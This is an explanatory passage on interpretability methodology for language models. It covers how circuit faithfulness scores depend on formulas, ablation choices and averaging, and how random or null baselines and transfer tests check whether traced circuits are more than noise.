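Circuits with few edges in common can reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, so researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness rather than its list of edges. But a faithfulness score also depends on errors in the ranking that produced the circuit, how the researchers ablated the rest of the model, and how they averaged over prompts.

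### The two formulas

Let *m* be the output measure, such as the logit gap between the right and wrong answers, averaged over the test prompts. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a full model *N* as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

Here *m*(*N*) is the gap in the intact model, *m*(∅) is the gap after ablating every part, and *m*(*C*) is the gap after ablating everything outside the circuit. The denominator is the whole effect that ablation can remove, and the numerator is the portion that the circuit preserves. Completeness has the same form, with the rest of the model, *N*∖*C*, in place of the circuit:

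*c*(*C*) = (*m*(*N*∖*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

In the invented Dallas example, the gap was +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. Replacing every activation with its Oakland value therefore gives *m*(∅) = −4. If a circuit on its own produces a gap of +2, its faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. If the rest of the model produces a gap of −3, completeness is (−3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.125.

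Other papers define faithfulness differently. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's gap by the model's without subtracting a baseline, which would give 2/4 = 0.5 here. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines it as the distance between the circuit's output and the model's, averaged over prompts. Lower is better on that measure, so a score of 0.1 could be good there but poor under the formula above.

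Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, report one minus completeness, which they call "kill". They point out that removing a circuit can destroy a behaviour because the circuit contains components that many tasks need. To check for this, they subtract the average damage the same removal does to other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks. But for three of the tasks, removing the circuit did more damage to the other tasks, on average, than to the one it was supposed to explain.

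### What a wrongly ranked edge does

Researchers usually measure faithfulness at a series of sizes, keeping the 10 highest-ranked edges, then the top 20, and so on. Suppose ten edges each supply a tenth of a behaviour and the others supply nothing. With a perfect ranking, faithfulness is 0.5 at five edges and 1 at ten. If the ranking alternates idle and useful edges, starting with an idle one, the top ten contain only five useful edges and score 0.5, and it takes 20 edges to reach 1. The idle edges don't lower faithfulness themselves, but they push useful ones down the ranking, so the behaviour seems to need twice as many edges as it does.

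Ranking one useful edge far too low can have a larger effect. If nine of the ten useful edges take the top nine ranks and the tenth ranks 5,000th, the curve reaches 0.9 at nine edges and stays there until the circuit has 5,000 edges.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each of a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions. The small Llama model they tested has 386,713 edges, and on average the circuits needed about 100,000 of them (26%) before they did better than randomly chosen edges. Either the model uses that many edges for such questions, or EAP-IG ranked the edges poorly.

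To find out, they looked for better circuits in the same model. They had noticed that a circuit traced on a paraphrase of a prompt sometimes reproduced the model's answer to the original prompt better than the circuit traced on the original. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, therefore searches among several candidate circuits. On questions from the same exam benchmark, circuits with only 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on average. Most of the 100,000 edges had evidently been included because of how the edges were ranked. The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, since a search over many candidates can also pick a circuit that matches one prompt by chance.

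Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how edges combine. Averaging over prompts helps reduce the noise. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges traced on single prompts recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance per prompt. A circuit of the same size traced on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the overall performance, although a score for a whole dataset isn't strictly comparable with an average over prompts.

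### Scores above 1, and curves that fall

Faithfulness can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Suppose that some edges together add 6 to the logit gap, others subtract 2, and the fully ablated model has a gap of zero. The full model's gap is then 4. A circuit with only the helpful edges has a gap of 6, so its faithfulness is 1.5. Adding the opposing edges lowers the score to 1, which is an improvement because the circuit now includes the parts of the model that reduce the gap.

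A curve can also fall because the circuit is incomplete. If a head receives its clean query but still has corrupted keys, it may attend to the wrong word and do worse than it did with both corrupted. The score recovers once the missing edges are added. A researcher can't distinguish this from the effect of adding opposing edges by the shape of the curve alone, but can check the signs of the edges added at that point.

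Scores far above 1 or far below 0 often have a simpler cause, which is that the denominator is close to zero.

### The same error on two prompts

Suppose that the fully ablated model again has a gap of zero, and that a circuit and the full model produce these effects on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
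| Prompt B | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.4 | 9.0 |
| Sum | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 | 1.0 |

The circuit misses by 0.4 logits on both prompts, yet its ratio looks nearly perfect on one and absurd on the other. The mean of the two ratios is 4.95, which exaggerates the error because prompt B dominates the mean. The ratio of the sums is exactly 1, which hides the error because the misses cancel out. The average size of the miss, 0.4 logits, avoids both problems and is easy to interpret next to the average effect of about 2 logits.

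The order of averaging and dividing has affected a published result. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing and reported that their name-completion circuit recovered 87% of the logit gap. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, repeated the calculation in the reverse order and got substantially higher percentages. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

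Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of sums for two reasons. Most methods average edge scores over prompts before choosing a circuit, so the circuit represents the model's summed behaviour. A ratio of sums also gives little weight to prompts on which the model's effect is tiny. Both reasons are sound, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel. Miller and colleagues warn that if scores vary widely between prompts, a circuit may owe its good average partly to scores far above 100% balancing scores below zero, so they want researchers to report the worst cases too.

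### One prompt, from 0.267 to about 80

One might expect a circuit traced on many prompts to fit some of them badly, since it is a compromise. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by using their method, CEAP, to trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They measured unfaithfulness, which is the distance from a perfect score:

*U* = |1 − *f*|.

The scores still varied greatly across prompts and circuit sizes. In GPT-2 small, with sentences of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]" and a target circuit size of 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. That prompt's unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges, then rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

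The 31-edge circuit is unlikely to be the better explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that two very different computations can happen to give the same output when they are compared on only one prompt. Adding edges may bring the circuit's behaviour closer to the model's overall while moving it further away on that prompt.

They therefore define *pessimistic unfaithfulness*, which gives each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger one:

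*Ū*(*k*) = max *U*(*j*), over all tested sizes *j* ≥ *k*.

If unfaithfulness is 0.3 at 10 edges, 5 at 100 and 0.1 at 1,000, the pessimistic values are 5, 5 and 0.1, so the lucky match at 10 edges no longer counts. On the problem prompt, the value at 31 edges would change from 0.267 to about 80. The pessimistic curve is easier to read because it never rises as edges are added, but a single bad result at a large size also worsens the scores of all the smaller circuits.

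### Why weak effects get bad scores

The magnification of errors when dividing by a small number only partly explains the pattern. If every edge's contribution shrank in proportion when the model's effect was weak, the circuit's error would shrink too, and the ratio would stay the same. Wu and colleagues found that the contributions shrink unevenly, which they call *selective contribution scaling*. The contributions of the most important edges change a lot between a prompt with a weak effect and one with a strong effect, while those of the many minor edges change little.

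For example, suppose the circuit's edges contribute 3.6 on prompt A and the excluded edges contribute 0.4, for a total of 4.0. On prompt B, the circuit's edges contribute 0.45 and the excluded edges −0.4, for a total of 0.05. The excluded edges' contribution is the same size on both prompts, but the circuit's contribution is only one-eighth as large on B. If we add absolute values instead, the circuit accounts for 90% of the total on A and only 53% on B.

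To measure this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Wu and colleagues sorted each prompt's edges by the size of their scores, converted the scores to shares of the total, and calculated

*μ* = Σ *u*ₗ · *l*,

where *u*ₗ is the share of the edge in place *l*. A higher *μ* means that more of the total comes from edges far down the list. With just two edges, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give *μ* = 1.1, while shares of 0.53 and 0.47 give 1.47. Prompts with weaker effects generally had a higher *μ*. On those prompts a circuit of fixed size contained a smaller share of the total, and its unfaithfulness was worse.

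### Is the variation harmless?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign, meaning that extreme scores come from how the measure works and not from important edges missing from the circuit. Prompts with weak effects tended to have high unfaithfulness, but when the researchers used the raw difference between circuit and model, without the division, these prompts generally had smaller differences than the others.

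The first of these correlations is weak evidence, because dividing by a small effect would produce it in almost any circuit, good or bad. The second is more informative, but it didn't always hold. On the task of naming a later year, the raw difference first rose with the strength of the effect and then fell, so Wu and colleagues limited that analysis to prompts in the first 70% of each template's range. Many of the correlations were also not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues attribute this to templates on which nearly every circuit is faithful, which leaves little variation to explain.

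A small raw difference can also matter more when the model is almost undecided. If only two answers are possible, a logit gap of 0.05 corresponds to a 51% probability of the right answer, and a gap of 0.45 to 61%. The circuit's probability on prompt B is therefore off by about ten percentage points. On prompt A, the same 0.4 difference in the logit gap changes the probability by only about one point, from 98% in the full model to 97% in the circuit.

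Results from Wu and Barez show that a bad score can be a real failure. They traced circuits for three marketing questions and measured how much more probability the model gave to the right option than to the average wrong one:

| Question | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Distance between circuit and model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.15 |
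| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 1.09 | −1.57 |

Question 1 fits the benign explanation. The denominator is only 0.12, so a difference of 0.14 more than doubles the score. On question 2, corrupting the prompt made the model prefer the right answer more, so the denominator is negative. The circuit prefers the right answer less strongly than the model does, but the score of 1.32 makes it appear to outperform the model.

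In Question 3, by contrast, the denominator is 0.43, which isn't tiny. The model gives the right answer nearly all the probability, while the circuit gives it less than the average wrong answer. This circuit contained 1.3% of the model's edges and came from EAP-IG, which Wu and Barez had found to work badly on such questions. The result therefore doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, whose conclusion assumes a reasonable tracing method and who tested short sentences built from templates. But it means we can't use their conclusion to excuse a bad score on a harder task.

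Wu and Barez propose a score called *normalised deviation faithfulness*, which divides the circuit's distance from the model by the usual denominator, caps the result at 1, and subtracts it from 1. The score always lies between 0 and 1 and treats overshooting and undershooting alike. But it gives questions 1 and 3 the same score of zero, although the circuit's error on question 3 is nearly eight times as large. The three raw values are more useful than either score because they show that the circuit is slightly off on question 1 and gets the answer wrong on question 3.

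### Six ways to vary the test

The concern about faithfulness scores largely goes back to 2024, when Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier papers. No two had used the same one. The methods differed in six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the nodes | heads and MLPs, separate queries, keys and values, neurons, or features |
| What to ablate | nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
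| Replacement value | zero, an average, random noise, or the value on another prompt |
| Token positions | every token or specific ones |
| Direction | damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one |
| Target | the circuit or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues then changed these choices for three published circuits. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues ablated whole nodes at specific tokens by replacing their values with averages. But they had described the circuit as a set of edges, and a node test also keeps edges outside that set. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100%. Using values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and was higher when the sentence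 introduced the repeated name first.

The second circuit, in a tiny attention-only model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. It was originally scored by how often its top answer was right, which was 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave a very different result. The score dropped sharply when the test was restricted to the token positions specified in the circuit, while replacing activations with averages raised the edge-ablation scores.

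The third circuit identifies a famous athlete's sport in Pythia-2.8B. The test counts how often the right sport has the highest logit out of three. Replacing activations outside the circuit with averages removes information about the athlete, so a circuit that contributes nothing should still be right about a third of the time. Replacing them with activations for another athlete pushes the model towards that athlete's sport, and the circuit's score fell to zero. The original claim was only about where the model recalls the sport, so this result didn't refute it. Ablating the circuit destroyed the model's performance with both kinds of replacement.

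Even when a model's algorithm is known, the choice of test can change whether an edge counts as necessary. Miller and colleagues looked for a single correct test in two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated from a known program. One of them calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter *x*. An edge in this model carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Swapping in the activation from another prompt of the same length therefore changes nothing, and the edge counts as unnecessary. But the edge counts as essential if the test sets its activation to zero, because that destroys the position information.

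An earlier paper counted the edge as part of the true circuit and then criticized three search algorithms for not fully recovering that circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. The right circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. The choice of replacement value determines this, often without the researcher noticing.

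Later work has confirmed how much the match between search and test matters. Mueller and colleagues tested all their circuits with values from matched prompts, but searched for some of them with averages. For name completion in GPT-2 small, the mean distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 when the search used matched prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Searching with matched prompts gave better scores in all 11 combinations of model and task, though sometimes only slightly. The advantage would presumably have been smaller if the test had used averages too.

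### Two areas under one curve

A comparison at one circuit size can be misleading if two curves cross. For their benchmark, MIB, Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve with two areas. If *C*ₖ is the circuit with a proportion *k* of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*,

with *k* running from 0 to 1 in both. The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is ideal. The distances from perfect faithfulness that Arora and colleagues found for RelP and EAP are CMD values.

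Suppose that faithfulness is 0, 1, 1.5, 1 and 1 at circuit sizes of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matches the model at every size, because the overshoot around 50% offsets the low scores below 25%. CMD counts both as errors and gives 0.25. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding parts that help the model do a task, and CMD for finding everything that affects its behaviour, including parts that work against the right answer.

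Comparing circuit sizes also requires a common unit. MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, with each edge weighted by the fraction of the node's output that the circuit includes. If the circuit keeps a tenth of the numbers in a head's output, each edge from that head counts as a tenth of an edge. Circuits made of whole nodes therefore count as large. For name completion in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.38 with nodes and 0.03 with edges.

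The benchmark also shows that exact scores for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit. Patching every edge individually gave a CMD of 0.02 for name completion in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the effects of single edges don't always sum to their combined effect, for example when one part of the model can compensate for the loss of another.

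Both areas have a weakness that matters for anyone who wants small circuits. Half of the horizontal axis lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, where almost any ranking does well, and at 100% every circuit scores exactly 1. Everything below 5% makes up only a twentieth of the axis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how this can reverse a verdict, with two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One rises from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other stays at zero until about 1% of the heads and then overshoots:

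| Summary (higher is better) | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The last row is their own measure. It puts circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1% to 2% counts as much as the step from 50% to 100%, and it treats scores above 1 as 1. The logarithmic scale favours small circuits, but because of the cap, leaving out the edges that oppose the answer doesn't lower a circuit's score.

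Which of two recent methods looks better also depends on the choice of summary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 model-task combinations from MIB. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshooting, and the higher circuit recognition score. But JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution.

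The two methods also train on different tests. Matryoshka Attribution ablates everything outside the circuit during training, which is how researchers measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself, which is how they measure completeness. In a separate comparison on 15 combinations, each method did better on the kind of test it had trained on, though Matryoshka Attribution led on faithfulness in only eight of the 15, while JuntaLearner led on kill in 12.

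### The winner depends on the threshold

Some researchers report the number of edges a circuit needs to reach a fixed level of faithfulness instead of reporting areas. Elimadi (2026) found in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* that comparisons of these edge counts can reverse depending on the level chosen.

Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. One copy had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly looks for the small disturbance to the token vectors that most increases the model's error, and the model learns to predict well despite it. Both copies got more than 99% of name-completion prompts right. Elimadi then traced circuits with EAP-IG and recorded the first size at which each reached a given faithfulness:

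| Model | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarially trained | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the ordinary model has a smaller circuit than the adversarially trained model, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large. The ordinary model has the better area under the curve, at 0.87 compared with 0.60. Depending on which single figure they reported, a researcher could truthfully conclude that adversarial training makes circuits larger, smaller or no different.

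The result at high thresholds seems solid because it held for all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks, and for another pair of models trained on different text. The ties are less certain because the sizes tested roughly double at each step. Two models that both reach 85% "at 1,000 edges" could differ by almost a factor of two in the number of edges they need.

Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too incomplete to call a circuit and takes the gap at the upper end to mean that the models really differ in how hard they are to reverse-engineer. Noise in the ranking could also explain the gap. A few underrated edges can keep a curve just below a high threshold until thousands more edges are added, and other research has linked adversarial training to more interpretable gradients. If EAP-IG ranks edges more accurately in the adversarially trained model, that model's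 circuit would look smaller at 95% even if both models used the same number of edges. Patching the edges added as the ordinary model's circuit grows from 4,000 to 16,000 edges would help show whether most of them are needed.

### What a paper needs to state

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their ablation method precisely and to test a circuit in the form in which they describe it, with edge ablation for a set of edges and specific tokens for a circuit defined at those tokens. Given the later results, a reader needs at least the following to interpret a score:

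- **The ablation:** all six choices, the prompts that supplied the replacement values, and whether the search for the circuit used the same method as the test.
- **The formula:** the output measure, the baseline, and whether 1 or 0 is ideal.
- **The raw values:** the average output of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model.
- **The averaging:** whether the researchers divided before or after averaging, and how far the circuit and the model differ on individual prompts, including how often they prefer different answers.
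- **The curve:** faithfulness at every size tested, whether the ranking used signed or absolute scores, and the sizes needed for several thresholds.
- **Completeness:** the result of ablating the circuit itself, with the same replacement values.

For prompts A and B, "faithfulness 1.0" would then become "a ratio of sums of 1.0, with an average effect of 2.03 logits in both the model and the circuit, and an average difference of 0.4 per prompt". Readers could then see that the perfect score came from two errors cancelling out.

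## What tests can show that a traced pathway is more than noise?

A faithfulness score of 0.8 means little if random circuits of the same size also score 0.8, so researchers need something to compare a traced pathway with. The easiest tests to pass use an untrained network or randomly chosen edges for comparison. Passing them can show that the pathway isn't pure estimation error, but not that it is the only explanation that fits. Harder tests compare the pathway with rival explanations of the same behaviour and with circuits traced on other inputs.

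### Running the method on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which tested many places in the brain without correcting for how many would pass by chance, found some where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. Without such a correction, a researcher who tests 10,000 neurons that play no role in a model's behavior should expect about 500 false positives at the usual 5% threshold.

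*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods have a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests often isn't enough. It cites several studies in which methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights and found that maps of the pixels that mattered to it could still look sensible. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders learn apparently interpretable features even from untrained transformers, so readable labels on an attribution graph are weak evidence that the model uses those concepts. Sutter and colleagues proved in the same year that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can find a match in a random network.

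The proposed remedy is to run the whole method on *B* null networks, which have the same architecture but lack the mechanism under study. If the method scores the trained network on some measure of fit, then

*p* = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

If three of 100 null networks do as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty null networks are enough to get *p* below 0.05, but only if none of them does as well as the trained network.

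The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network's activations still carry information about the input words, and a probe can learn that "awful" suggests a bad review.

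In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes explained about 45% of the variation using only the token vectors, before any layer had processed them. They still explained 38% after the vectors had passed through layers with random weights. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography. But comparing them only with random guessing would have overstated how much they had learned, because some of the information was already in the token vectors.

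Researchers can choose different null networks to answer different questions:

- **Random weights throughout:** does the result depend on training at all?
- **Trained token vectors with random layers:** does it depend on anything beyond the words themselves?
- **Random weights in one block:** does it depend on what that block learned?
- **Randomly rotated activations:** would any other set of axes have worked as well?
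- **A partly trained model:** did the result appear before the model could do the task?

For the Dallas map, faithfulness would be a poor measure of fit. An untrained network assigns almost equal probability to Austin and Sacramento, so computing the score would involve dividing by a number close to zero. A better measure is the correlation between the attribution scores and real patching effects, which *Dead Salmons* also suggests for attribution methods. Passing such a test shows only that the method responds to something the model learned.

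### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A second kind of baseline keeps the trained model but picks edges at random. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, turned this idea into formal tests in 2024, along with three stricter tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
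- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should reveal nothing about the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge in the circuit should matter more than removing nearly any edge from random paths that the researchers add to it.

They applied the tests to two circuits in tiny models compiled from known programs and to four that researchers had found in trained models:

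| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Copying a repeated sequence (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name completion | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it closely matches the model, because the test counts how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that falls short by 0.01 logits on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. A circuit also passes the three strict tests unless the data show a fault, so the tests are easier to pass with a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults.

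The minimality test is the most useful for finding irrelevant edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the later-years circuit, and a fifth of those in the name-completion circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Researchers had worked out both circuits by hand, so manual methods, like automatic ones, can include irrelevant edges.

All four circuits from trained models were far better than random ones. The name-completion and later-years circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This result is less impressive if the model needs many specific edges. If a behaviour requires 50 particular edges, a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The comparison shows that the chosen edges matter as a group, but an individual edge could still be irrelevant.

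Researchers can also check whether removing the traced circuit does more damage than removing control sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces how four models distinguish living from non-living things. Removing the top-ranked circuit reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while removing control sets left it between 0.58 and 0.76. This gap makes it very unlikely that the ranking was mostly noise.

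But the damage from ablating a circuit doesn't reliably measure how much of the task the circuit covers. When Shi and colleagues used replacement values from matched prompts, ablating only the name-completion circuit changed the output more than ablating the whole model did, possibly because the parts that work against the right answer were still active.

As in the salmon example, running many tests makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test 20 useless circuits at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of edges they tested within a circuit. But researchers often look at one result before deciding what to test next, and a correction for a fixed number of tests doesn't cover this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers choose tests this way.

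### Tens of thousands of perfect explanations

A circuit that beats every random baseline can still be one of many that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ.

They first looked for circuits that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

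Starting from an algorithm didn't produce a single explanation of how the network computes XOR. The researchers wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. The outputs always agreed for 159 matches, which included at least one for each algorithm.

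These totals may exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Some circuits may also differ only by a neuron that does nothing. Still, the two algorithms explain the network's answer differently, and the tests couldn't distinguish between them.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't single one out either, and the researchers doubt that we should reject a completely different interpretation just because it uses one more neuron.

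Training a network on several logical operations at once, up to four, significantly reduced the number of explanations. This gives some reason for optimism about language models, which have to use the same parts for a huge number of tasks. But the largest network that Méloux and colleagues tried, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models.

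### Why more data cannot choose between them

*Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example of the problem. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The possible circuits are *A* alone, *B* alone, or both, with any node outside the circuit set to 0.

| Test | Full model | Circuit *A* | Circuit *B* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
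| *X* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, with *A* set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *X* = 0, with *B* set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows cover every possible input, and all three circuits score perfectly on both, so more examples would only repeat these rows. More data help distinguish explanations when their true scores differ and our measurements are imprecise. These circuits have equal true scores, so they would tie even if measured perfectly.

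Preferring small circuits rules out one candidate but doesn't decide between *A* and *B*, which play identical roles. One researcher may publish circuit *A* and another circuit *B*, and both answers are equally good. If their methods choose between the nodes at random, the instability looks like sampling variation, but larger samples won't remove it.

The last two rows break the tie by adding activation patching, in which the researcher sets one node to the value it would have on the other input. Circuit *B* doesn't include *A*, so it wrongly predicts that changing *A* will have no effect. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts all four results.

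The right test was easy to find here because we knew there were two routes. In a large model, some backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. *Dead Salmons* therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than presenting one as the answer.

Language models show signs of the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that ACDC, the search method that removes edges one at a time, returned substantially different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. ACDC is usually considered close to deterministic, but we would expect this result if some edges can replace each other. If either of two edges is enough, the search can remove whichever it tests first, and then has to keep the other.

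### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

If different circuits are just different samples from a set of equally good answers, a circuit traced on one kind of input should also work on another. Makou and colleagues tested this with rare and common words. In their task, the model has to continue "A B C D E T … A B C D E" with "T", where "…" stands for ten unrelated words. All the words in a prompt are about equally common.

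The researchers divided words into four frequency bands by how often each word appears in the models' training text. Every band had 703 lower-case words with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands. For each condition, they created three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

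The circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the band it came from. All 75 outperformed 100 random circuits with the same number of edges, and removing any of them reduced accuracy to almost zero. The random baseline was fairly weak because the random circuits' edges didn't have to form connected routes.

The circuits also differed between rare and common words. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands, with average Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models, and in the four larger ones, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Someone who compared only the lists of edges could easily have concluded that the models had a separate mechanism for each band.

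### Do the edges work on other words?

Makou and colleagues first identified a strict core, consisting of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the other edges from one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own band.

This ratio, called efficiency, would be close to 0 if the added edges were specialised and 1 if they were equally useful everywhere. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, for an efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

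The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. In all five models, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet edges found in only one condition reportedly close almost none of that gap. The test therefore probably added every circuit edge outside the core, including many that other bands share. If so, it shows that whole circuits transfer well but is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

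The strict core of shared edges kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When Makou and colleagues instead kept every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model with more than 70M parameters.

Interchangeable edges would explain why requiring an edge in every circuit works so badly. Suppose one step needs either edge P or edge Q, and three circuits contain P while two contain Q. The step fails in the strict core, which has neither edge, but works in a majority core, which has P. With two options and five circuits, one edge always has a majority.

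Circuits from different datasets within the same band behaved the same way. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet a circuit did about as well on another dataset as on its own. Most of the differences between circuits therefore came from the extraction rather than from what the model was doing.

Makou and colleagues repeated the analysis with EAP-IG, which chose substantially different edges from ACDC. The EAP-IG circuits were much less accurate at the same size but, like the ACDC circuits, had no consistent advantage on their own bands. Another 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, gave similar transfer efficiencies, between 0.94 and 0.99 for the three bands with matched word lengths. However, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, as they had been in the copying task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

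Transfer is a useful test because it can fail. When Wu and colleagues swapped circuits between two subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, one circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb forms.

### Swapping internal states between prompts

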